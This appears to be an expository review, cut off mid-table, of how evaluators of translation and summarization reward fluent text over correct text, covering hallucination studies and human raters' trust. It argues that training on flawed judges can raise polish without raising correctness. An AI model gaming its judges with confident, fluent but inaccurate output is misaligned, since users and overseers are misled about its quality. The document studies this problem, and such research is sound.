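# Fluency and correctness in the evaluation of generated text: how judges come to reward polish, and how to measure the two apart

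## Fluency, faithfulness and correctness: the terms and the argument

Programs that translate, summarize and answer questions now write text that is nearly always grammatical and often pleasant to read. Whether the text is correct is a separate question that takes more work to answer. Evaluations of generated text cover both. The judges can be people, formulas or other language models, and developers use their scores to compare finished systems and to train new ones. A judge that gives good prose too much credit, or misses the mistakes in it, can therefore distort both the comparisons and the training.

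Translation researchers separated the two qualities early. The ALPAC project of the 1960s rated translations for "intelligibility" and "fidelity", as Flamich, Vilar and colleagues recount in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), and DARPA, the US military's research agency, later used "adequacy" and "fluency". The pair then partly fell out of favour because researchers had not agreed on formal definitions and systems tuned for accuracy alone had begun to produce fluent translations anyway.

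### Terms and hard cases

*Fluency* is how well a text reads as language to someone who does not check what it says. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency in translation as grammatical correctness and naturalness. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs an AI judge not to penalize "false, implausible, or unsupported claims" when scoring fluency. Fluency is one part of *polish*, which covers every surface quality that makes a text attractive. Polish also includes length, layout and *assertiveness*, which is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true.

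In translation, *adequacy* is how fully and accurately the output conveys the meaning of the source. *Faithfulness* requires only that everything in the text have support in the source, so the text may leave things out. A one-line summary of a long document can be faithful, but a translation that skips half the document is inadequate even if the rest is right. *Factuality* is truth about the world, whatever the source says. Checking factuality requires an outside authority, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, whereas checking against the source requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. *Correctness* is a loose term for whichever of these a task requires.

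An output can be faithful to its source or factually correct without being both. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One system's summary gave it as 2016, which is true but has no support in the article. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a sharper example, in which the context gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998. That answer is factual but unfaithful, while repeating 2001 would have been faithful but wrong.

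A clumsy translation can be more accurate than a fluent one. Flamich and colleagues give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps this information but sounds odd.

Suppose a leaflet warns that patients should not take a medicine with food, and the translation reads "Patients should take this medicine with food." The translation is perfectly fluent. Its adequacy is hard to rate, because most of the content came through but the patient will do the opposite of what the leaflet advises. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2007), Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues had annotators rate how much of the meaning survived, from 5 ("All") through "Most", "Much" and "Little" to 1 ("None"). The annotators had no instructions on how to quantify meaning,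 so one could defend "Most" for the leaflet and another "None".

### Hallucination

Hallucination is the least settled of the terms. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, compare it with psychological hallucination, an unreal perception that feels real, because hallucinated text reads as fluent and seems to rest on some real context. Maynez and colleagues give a working definition for summaries, in which a summary contains a hallucination if the document does not support some span of it. Paraphrases and sound inferences do not count as hallucinations.

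They then divide hallucinations by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article names Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival and does not confirm that he had ever been mayor. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that the source does not contain, such as the first name in "Nigel Goldsmith". Either kind can be true. The year 2016 was extrinsic and correct. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the presidency but does not connect them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" above it has produced a correct intrinsic hallucination.

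Later writers defined these terms differently. Ji and colleagues call output intrinsic only when it contradicts the source, and extrinsic when the source can neither support nor refute it. Under that definition the phrase about Khan arguably becomes extrinsic, since nothing in the article rules out an earlier term as mayor. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines extrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the model's training data. Many recent papers use "hallucination" for any fluent falsehood, without reference to a source.

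Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that these definitions differ mostly in what they take as the truth. Their test case is a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state which reference counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A text then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false on those terms. A drawback of this definition is that an addition nobody can verify does not count as a hallucination, because its status is "unknown" rather than "false". In the sections below, "hallucination"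 has the older sense of content that the source does not support, which includes such additions. The exception is translation research, where the word usually means fluent output with no connection to the source.

Researchers also disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues, who found no consensus, accept additions that are factual and improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Ji and colleagues report little tolerance for such additions in summarization and more in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging.

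### How a text gets its score

Overlap metrics compare the output with a reference, a text that a person wrote. BLEU, the traditional metric in translation, computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, counts shared words and word pairs, and measures the longest sequence in common. In the leaflet example, with the correct sentence as reference, all seven words of the bad translation match, and so do five of its six word pairs. Newer metrics such as Comet and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings, and some versions need only the source text, without a reference.

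Human raters may score an output on a scale, rank several outputs, or mark individual errors. In translation, a standard method for marking errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators give each error a category and a severity. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs.

Unlike a judge that is only given a prompt, a reward model is trained on comparisons in which raters picked the better of two answers. It learns to predict their choice, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

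### What "overweighting" means

Suppose a judge scores a text by adding its fluency and its adequacy, each out of 100, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × fluency + (1 − *w*) × adequacy

Output A reads beautifully and gets almost everything wrong, with fluency 95 and adequacy 10. Output B is awkward and accurate, with fluency 40 and adequacy 90. A wins when

95*w* + 10(1 − *w*) > 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*)

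which simplifies to 135*w* > 80, so *w* must exceed about 0.59.

A judge overweights fluency when *w* is larger than the purpose of the text warrants, so a high *w* is not necessarily an error. If a medical leaflet warrants 0.2, a judge who applies 0.5 is overweighting fluency, but B still wins, so nobody could detect the overweighting from this pair. A judge who applies 0.7 also gets the verdict wrong.

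The stated weight can also understate fluency's influence. If a group of systems ranges only from 80 to 85 in adequacy but from 40 to 95 in fluency, then with *w* at 0.3, differences in adequacy can move the score by at most 3.5 points and differences in fluency by up to 16.5, so fluency largely decides the ranking. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) studies this effect in translation contests, where the overall human ranking follows whichever quality varies more among the competing systems. It measures which quality the ranking favours by dividing the variance of adequacy by the sum of the two variances. In the contest data that Shayegh, Peter and colleagues examined, the variance averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, so adequacy's share was about three quarters and the ranking favoured adequacy.

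### Three explanations for one verdict

A judge may pick A over B without caring too much about style. There are at least three possible explanations for the choice, and they call for different fixes.

The judge may prefer polish. Such a judge sees that A is wrong but gives polish a weight of 0.7, and so scores A 69.5 and B 55. Pointing out the errors would not change the scores, because the judge already knew about them. Only different instructions or priorities would help.

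Alternatively, the judge may be unable to see the error. Suppose the judge puts a weight of 0.3 on fluency. With the true scores, B would win by 75 to 35.5, but the judge mistakenly takes A's adequacy to be 90. The two outputs now look equally accurate, so A wins at any weight above zero. People reading a translation from a language they do not know are normally in this position. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) note that such readers can readily judge fluency but typically have no way of knowing adequacy. They call output that is fluent but inadequate "misleading". The remedy is to give the judge more information, through the source, a reference, an expert or more time.

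The third possibility is a halo effect, in which a good general impression colours the judgement of particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. Both groups had the information they needed to judge these qualities independently. In the running example, suppose the judge's impression of adequacy is the average of the true adequacy and the fluency. A's adequacy then appears to be 52.5 and B's 65, and with *w* still at 0.3, A wins by 65.25 to 57.5. More information may not fix this, but separating the judgements might. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested AI judges on student essays and halved the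 halo effect by requesting each sub-score in a separate call. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the AI judges than in trained people.

Many reported failures fit more than one of these explanations. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes AI judges that reward fluent but inaccurate text and mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that AI judges often conflate fluency with relevance. Such a result shows that the verdict was wrong. To find out why, an experimenter has to vary what the judge knows, or the order and form in which it gives the scores.

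### When fluency is good evidence

Judges who rely on fluency are often right. In five datasets from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues found that the more fluent system was also more adequate in 67 to 74 percent of system pairs. In 2007, annotators' scores for the two qualities were so close that Callison-Burch and colleagues wondered whether the distinction was false.

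Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found that human ratings of accuracy and fluency correlated at 0.39 across a whole WMT collection, but usually correlated negatively among rival translations of the same sentence. For "I issued you a refund of the book", the German version with the plain verb for "gave" scored 25 out of 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy, while a version with the exact but stiffly formal verb scored 23 for fluency and 25 for accuracy. They argue that if all good candidates are about equally probable as translations, and that probability is proportional to accuracy times fluency, then a candidate with more of one must have less of the other. Flamich and colleagues prove a related result for whole systems, that the best accuracy a system can reach never rises as the required naturalness increases.

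So fluency helps to tell a good system from a poor one, but it is less useful for picking the best of several good answers. Raters do something close to this when they compare answers for a reward model, though Lim and colleagues tested only translations.

Fluency is also valuable in itself. In Martindale and Carpuat's survey, one disfluent translation was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful participants failed a simple comprehension question about it. Lim and colleagues observe that accuracy matters more in legal texts, while fluency may take priority in casual conversation.

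### The argument

The concern about polish and training is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fluent text can be unfaithful or false.
2. Judges overweight polish, or miss the errors under it.
3. Training optimizes the verdicts of those judges.
4. So training can raise polish without raising correctness.

The first premise is easy to support logically. Flamich and colleagues imagine a "translator" that ignores its input and prints random text by native writers. Its output would be perfectly natural but useless. How often real systems do something similar has to be measured. The second premise is more open to dispute and may hold for only some judges. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues found that popular translation metrics generally track adequacy more closely than fluency. The third premise describes RLHF directly, but the pressure exists without it. Shayegh and Kazemi note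 that the metrics that do best at WMT shape the next generation of translation systems.

The conclusion uses "can" because the outcome also depends on how easy adequacy and fluency are to improve. With *w* at 0.3, a point of adequacy adds 0.7 to the score and a point of fluency adds 0.3. Suppose the judge sees every error, but a point of adequacy takes three times as much training as a point of fluency. Training for fluency then raises the score faster, until there is no fluency left to gain. If the judge cannot see the errors, improving adequacy does not raise the score, however much training goes into it.

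## How translation and summarization systems produce fluent, unfaithful text

The first premise, that fluent text can be unfaithful or false, is easiest to test in machine translation, where researchers could run two generations of systems on the same sentences. When they failed, the older statistical systems tended to produce visibly broken sentences, while the neural systems that replaced them often produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the source.

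### Why a neural translator can ignore its source

A phrase-based statistical system uses a large table of short phrases and their translations, extracted from human translations. To translate a sentence, the system divides it into phrases, looks up candidate translations for each and searches for the combination with the best score. Part of the score comes from a language model, which gives higher scores to word sequences that are common in the target language. The chosen phrases must account for every word of the source. If a word isn't in the table, the system usually copies it into the output.

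A neural system writes its translation one word at a time, or more exactly one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source sentence *x* and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole translation *y* is the product of these probabilities:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

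Without the source *x*, this formula would describe an ordinary language model, which continues a text with whatever usually comes next. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) describe a neural translator as a language model of the target language conditioned on the source in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. The formula doesn't force the output to cover the source, whereas the older search did.

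A translation network usually follows the source when the material is familiar, because the source was the best guide to the next word during training and the network learned to use it. An unfamiliar source can produce an internal representation unlike any the network had in training, which gives it little usable information. The words already written still predict the next word well, so the translation continues in good English with less and less connection to the source.

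This happened in the middle of a sentence in one system that Müller and colleagues trained on medical text. The German source states that production in Turkey equals 1.3% of Chinese production. The output garbles Turkey's name, gets the percentage right and then continues "of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers use these cells to manufacture medicines, so in medical documents "Chinese" is a strong cue for "hamster ovary".

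Neural translation systems also leave out more than statistical ones. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared a neural and a statistical system with identical BLEU scores on German news. Of the 64,379 source words examined, the neural system dropped an estimated 3,769 and the statistical system an estimated 2,274. When neither system had seen the German verb for "closed in on", the neural system produced "police stabbed him", while the statistical system produced "police einkesselte him", which lets a reader see that something is missing.

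### Translation outside the training domain

Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a statistical system on each of five kinds of text (laws, medical documents, software texts, translations of the Koran and film subtitles), then tested every system on all five. The two types did about equally well on the kind of text they were trained on. On other kinds, the neural system had the lower BLEU score in 17 of the 20 combinations of training and test text. On legal text, for example, the neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9, and the statistical one scored 10.2.

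The subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" means "Look around you". The neural system trained on software texts translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran as "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless but obviously wrong. Neural output was not always fluent, and the neural system trained on legal texts produced "Sughum gravecorn". Scarce training data could also lead to fluent but unfaithful output. With about 0.4 million words of English-Spanish text, a neural system turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a well-formed Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination.

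Koehn and Knowles gave examples but did not count how often neural output was both fluent and wrong. Müller and colleagues did count this, for a statistical system and a Transformer, the newer type of neural network on which current language models are based. They trained both systems on 1.1 million German-English sentence pairs from medical documents, then tested them on medical text and on the other four kinds of text that Koehn and Knowles had used. The Transformer was clearly better on medical text, with a BLEU score of 61.5 against 58.4. On the other four kinds, the average scores were practically the same, at 11.7 and 11.8.

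The main author then annotated a random sample of 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced which translation. The sample also included the human reference translations as a control. The annotator judged adequacy by reading the source and the translation, and chose between adequate, partially adequate and inadequate. The annotator judged fluency from the translation alone, on a similar three-point scale. Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate and at least partially fluent.

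On medical text, 2% of the neural translations and 1% of the statistical ones met this definition. On the unfamiliar domains, the figures were 35% and 4%. The German for "But be subtle about it" became "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", and the output included a section number.

Both systems did badly on these texts, with 84% of the neural and 57% of the statistical translations inadequate. The neural system's failures were harder for a reader to spot, because about two in five of its inadequate translations read at least partly well, compared with one in fourteen of the statistical system's. The nearly equal BLEU scores do not reflect this difference.

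The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on one annotator, who could probably often guess the system from leftover German words, but this is unlikely to account for an eightfold or ninefold difference. The conditions were also extreme, since few people would use a system trained only on medical text to translate film dialogue. The difficulty of the texts does not explain the result. When Müller and colleagues trained the same types of system on all five domains together, the neural system's average BLEU score on the four other domains rose to 35.4, ahead of the statistical system's 30.1.

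They also tried several remedies. The most successful was *reconstruction*, which trains the network so that the original sentence can be recovered from its translation. It cut hallucinations from 35% to 29% but made the output somewhat less fluent. Another method, which trained the network on words split into pieces in varying ways, made the output more fluent in some domains but left hallucinations at 37%.

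### Fragile sentences and bad training data

Like an unfamiliar domain, a small change to the input can make a system produce output completely detached from the source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) inserted a single word into sentences that common neural systems had translated acceptably, and counted a hallucination if the new translation shared almost no words with the old one. According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the experiment, this method produced hallucinations for 73% of the sentences in a German-English test set. The rate fell to 48% when the system compared several candidate translations as it wrote, and to 15% for a small Transformer. These figures show how easily someone searching for failures could break the systems, but they provide little evidence about the error rate on ordinary input.

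Agarwal and colleagues found that training on disturbed sentences made hallucinations much rarer, but they did not establish why the systems were so fragile. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea that the fragile sentences are ones the model has memorized. They trained ten models on different random parts of a corpus of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. For each pair they then calculated

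memorization = average score with the pair in training − average score without it

where the score measures how closely the model's translation matches the reference. A high value means that the model translates the sentence well only if it has seen that very sentence. One of the most memorized examples was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

Next they took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others, and tried 30 common words, one at a time, at the front of each. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences but in only 1 of the random ones. The gap depends on how translations are scored. When only an exact match with the reference counted, the figures were 8 and 4.

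For hallucinations on undisturbed input, Raunak and colleagues suspected the training data. Developers collect much of their translated text from the web by automatic matching, and some of the resulting pairs do not belong together. The experimenters added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the corpus, about 12% of the total, and varied the pattern:

- In one version, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times, every time opposite a different and unrelated German sentence. The resulting model hallucinated on 9 of 21 German test sentences that it had never seen. In 8 cases it reproduced an English training sentence word for word. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, it wrote "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".
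- In another version, 21 German sentences each appeared 1,000 times opposite ever-changing English ones. Asked to translate those German sentences, the model fell into repetitive loops for 16 of the 21.

A model trained without the added pairs did neither. With only 21 test sentences, the percentages are rough, and both effects were weaker in the English-to-German direction, at 2 and 10 sentences. Still, the experiment shows that particular faults in the data can cause particular kinds of hallucination. On the ordinary test set, the two damaged models had BLEU scores of 33.3 and 34.0, against 33.7 for the undamaged one, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed the faults.

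Developers also train translation models on an existing model's translations instead of human ones. This practice, called *distillation*, can multiply the problem. Raunak and colleagues used an approximate automatic detector and found 41 suspected hallucinations in the human translations of their corpus. When a model trained without added noise retranslated the same sentences, the detector flagged 120. It flagged 688 in the translations by the model that had copied training sentences.

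A hallucination that reads smoothly may still leave traces inside the model that someone reading only the translation cannot see. Raunak and colleagues observed that the model drew on a narrower part of the source when it translated memorized sentences, a pattern already seen in hallucinations. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) propose detecting hallucinations by measuring the percentage that the source contributes to the translation. They note that on natural hallucinations, even the probability that a model assigns to its own output had been more informative than earlier detection methods.

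### Summaries and their references

A neural summarizer also predicts each word from a source and the words already written, so it too can drift from the source. Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 500 articles from the test set of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each article had five summaries, one by a BBC journalist and four by neural systems trained on the collection.

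After practising in two pilot rounds, three annotators read the 2,500 summaries and marked every span that the article did not support. They were told to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, a strict rule that excludes many doubtful cases. In a separate task, the annotators saw only the summaries and marked words that were repetitive or made the sentence incoherent.

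| Writer of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic (misrepresents the article) | Extrinsic (adds to the article) | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 20.3% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 11.5% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 9.5% |
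| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | 0.8% |

Every system hallucinated in more than 70% of its summaries, and most of those summaries were coherent. Annotators then checked the hallucinated machine summaries against the articles, Wikipedia and Google. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false across the four systems combined. The share was about 96% for the copying system and just under 90% for the pretrained one. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators found evidence for everything in it, so the "false" group may include true statements that nobody could confirm.

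The journalists' own rate of 76.9%, the most surprising number in the table, results from how the collection was built. The "summary" of each article is its introductory sentence, and the rest of the article need not repeat it. A journalist may give a full name, a place or a year only in that sentence, and a system that receives only the rest of the article then has no way to get that detail from its input. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these additions were true and did not check them.

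Standard training then teaches the model to add unsupported details, because it maximizes the likelihood of the reference. For each reference word, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In the Goldsmith example, the journalist's summary also contained the unsupported year 2016. A cautious model that assigns "2016" a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.6, while one that has learned to guess a likely year and assigns it 0.5 receives only 0.7. Over thousands of such examples, the model learns to include specific details in summaries of this style, whether or not the article contains them.

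Even when the reference is faithful, likelihood training penalizes invented words no differently from any other departure from the reference. If the next word in the reference is "Zac", the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to "Zac". The penalty is the same whether the remaining probability went to "Nigel", which would be false, or to "Mr", which would be harmless.

The figure of over 70% therefore describes systems that imitated an unusually unfaithful set of references, and it shouldn't be applied to summarizers in general. Maynez and colleagues argue that longer summaries must contain hallucinations too, because they are harder to write. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how often hallucinations occur.

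Bad references also cannot explain all of the unfaithful text. The systems misrepresented material from the article, an error called intrinsic hallucination, in 17% to 20% of their summaries, while the journalists did so in 7%. The network that could copy words from the article added the least outside material but had the highest rate of intrinsic hallucination, because a summary can copy names and events correctly and still relate them incorrectly.

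Maynez and colleagues also used a classifier to choose, from the four machine summaries of each article, the one that the article most probably implied. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The chosen summaries had less word overlap with the references, but a more faithful summary would be expected to lose some overlap when the references are themselves unfaithful.

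### Does fluency come at the price of faithfulness?

The pretrained summarizer was incoherent less often than the other Transformer (9.5% against 11.5%) and faithful more often (26.9% against 20.7%). If true additions also count as acceptable, its lead grows, to 34.7% against 25.3%. This counts against the idea, suggested by the translation results, that neural systems gained fluency by giving up accuracy. The two summarizers had the same architecture, but the pretrained one started from the weights of BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of general text, while the other started from random weights. Maynez and colleagues suggest that the earlier training helped it both to recognize what an article was about and to add correct background knowledge.

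This evidence comes from one pretrained model, and its improvement in coherence was small. A second, based on an early GPT model, did so badly on automatic measures that the researchers left it out of the human evaluation. Among the other three systems, by contrast, the Transformer without pretraining was much more coherent than the copying network but somewhat less faithful. Over all the summaries, repetition and incoherence barely correlated with faithfulness. So the two qualities can rise together or separately, and an improvement in one is poor evidence of an improvement in the other.

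The evidence from translation is similarly mixed. Müller and colleagues found that the neural system roughly matched the human references in both fluency and faithfulness on familiar medical text. A gap between the two qualities appeared only when the source was unfamiliar, and the best remedy they found reduced fluency somewhat. A better model can improve both at once, but a developer adjusting an existing model may still have to give up some of one to improve the other.

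### Hallucination rates in 2025 and 2026

Hallucinated translations, which have no connection to the source, have become rare, at least for news in well-resourced languages. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on the older open-weight language model Llama 2. The model translated about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. The hallucination rate was 0.01% for German, 0.04% for Czech and Russian, 0.08% for Icelandic and 0.46% for Chinese. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals could make a hallucination significantly more likely.

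Tang and colleagues measured these rates with BLASER 2.0-QE, a neural metric that scores how closely a translation matches its source in meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). They counted a translation as a hallucination if it scored 2.5 or less. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese and 87% of the German translations flagged this way. Nobody checked how many hallucinations the metric missed, and a translation with one invented phrase would normally score well above 2.5. The rates therefore measure only gross failures and cannot be compared with the 35% that Müller and colleagues found by hand on unfamiliar text, or even with their 2% on familiar text.

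Tang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer sound translations to its own hallucinated ones, and the hallucination rate fell by a further 96% on average. They used BLASER both to select the training examples and to measure the improvement, so the result shows mainly that the model now avoids the hallucinations BLASER can detect.

Rates for summarization are harder to pin down. Much of the public evidence comes from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which reports the percentage of a model's summaries that contain hallucinations. The leaderboard usually tests each model on hundreds of samples, according to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey, cites it for a rate of about 3% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The survey also cites evaluations of long-document summaries that found twelve factual errors per 1,000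 tokens. At that rate, a 250-token summary would contain three errors on average, and very few summaries would have none. The two figures are second-hand and come from different tasks, but they show how much a "hallucination rate" depends on the length of the text and on whether one counts summaries or errors.

Definitions of factuality also differ. *AraHalluEval* (2025), an evaluation of Arabic models, includes grammar among its five indicators of factuality in summaries, along with wrong names, wrong values, fabrication and faulty inference, so a grammatical error can count as a factual error.

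Newer measurements exist for a neighbouring task, in which a model answers questions from documents it has been given:

- Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models in 30 European languages. In Icelandic, about 60% of the answers by the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did better, and rates were higher in languages with less training data. An automatic classifier trained on artificial hallucinations did the counting.
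- *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports 94.7% faithfulness for the open-weight model GLM-4.5 with about 32,000 tokens of documents, and no invented answers to questions about things that do not exist. That test had relatively few questions. With four times as much text, the small model Granite-4-Tiny invented an answer to 96.3% of the questions about non-existent things.

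Neither result measures how often summaries are unfaithful, but they suggest that a single figure for "current models" would mean little, because results vary so much with model size, language and type of question.

### Smaller errors that are harder to find

The errors that remain in good translations often consist of a few plausible words. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe cases from their work at the translation company Language Weaver. An English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributes the programme to North Korea. The guess may well be right, but it is not in the source and would be politically sensitive in some contexts. Additions in two Italian translations made advertisements more appealing than the originals. A balcony's "view of the sea" became a "breathtaking"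 view, and a large colour screen became large "and bright".

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) has its annotators label unwarranted added detail as "over-translation". Vasileva and Sim noticed the problem when their company's quality-estimation model, which rates translations without a reference, rated some outputs higher than human translators did. Older systems' errors were easy to spot because the output was endless repetition or gibberish, but these additions were fluent and on topic.

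They tested how well software could find them on 197 English-Italian segments, 22 of which contained small additions. (This was a test set, so 22 in 197 is not an error rate.) A version of the quality-estimation model trained specifically on such errors found 4 of the 22. A second method matched the words of the translation to the words of the source and flagged any run of two or more unmatched words in the translation. It found 17 but also raised 59 false alarms. In another collection, where most of the faults were refusals to translate or added explanations, the same method found all 54 cases, and about nine in ten of its alarms were correct.

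The problem is difficult partly because good translators also add words. When "Al's was around the corner" becomes "Al's shop was around the corner" in Italian, the extra noun helps the reader and is almost certainly what the writer meant. Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were clearly helpful additions of this kind. Many of the others occurred because translating one English word took several Italian words, and some were hard even for the researchers to classify.

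People also have trouble with errors of this size. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared repeated rounds of human error annotation on the same translations. The overlap between the spans annotators marked was at most 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones. Agreement on whether a passage had no errors at all was 0.10. The passages could be several paragraphs long, and annotators often disagreed about whether a slight imperfection in a nearly perfect translation of that length was an error.

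## How human raters respond to polish and to errors

The second premise of the argument is that judges overweight polish or miss the errors under it. Psychology gives a reason to expect this of people. *Processing fluency* is the ease with which the mind takes in information, and people are more likely to believe statements they take in easily. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues explain in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) that repetition or a native accent can make a statement seem truer, though neither is evidence. They class this as a halo effect, but giving raters a source or reference may help here, because raters who have no evidence can rely on ease of reading instead.

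The problem also affects published research. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 had used rating scales, which record a rater's impression, to measure the correctness and completeness of model answers.

### Readers who see only the translation

Martindale and Carpuat tested how disfluent and inadequate translations affect readers' trust. They showed 89 adults in the United States five news translations, presented as the work of one system. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then saw a human translation of the same text and rated their trust again. Only the fourth translation differed between groups. For the same passage, a control group of 29 saw a good translation, 32 people saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw one that was fluent but misleading.

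After the disfluent translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered as soon as participants saw another good translation. In the misleading group, trust in the system fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.18). Seeing the human version made no difference to average trust in the misleading translation, which was 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

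These results do not show that readers are indifferent to accuracy. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed that it had a different meaning. The experiment was a pilot with one example per condition, and a moderate loss of trust could go undetected in a group of 28. Also, 57% of the misleading group started out with a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of the disfluent group.

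The drop in trust in the disfluent group was partly reasonable, because that translation was also fairly low in adequacy and many participants could not work out what it meant. The third translation gave better evidence that ease of reading mattered. Annotators had judged it fluent and accurate, but participants apparently found it hard to understand, and trust dipped in all three groups.

A fluent mistranslation can be dangerous in a hospital. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of Google Translate on emergency department instructions, in which it translated an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking to the kidney doctor into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it. The paper also points out that users tend to trust systems more as the systems improve, which leaves them less prepared for the rare serious error.

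In an experiment cited by Deng and colleagues, translating the output back into the users' own language as a check increased their trust without helping them identify poor translations. Some of the 20 American clinicians whom Deng and colleagues interviewed did adjust to what they could check, using machine translation only for languages they partly knew. One surgeon used it for Spanish, where she could see whether the result was right, and avoided it for other languages.

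### Confident tone and length

If people use style as evidence of correctness, changing only the style of an answer should change how correct it seems. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by varying assertiveness. They gave five language models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer.

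The instructions might have changed the real number of errors, so the three researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the error rates after they removed answers in which the model had refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Misrepresents the request, according to crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request, according to the researchers |
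|---|---|---|---|---|
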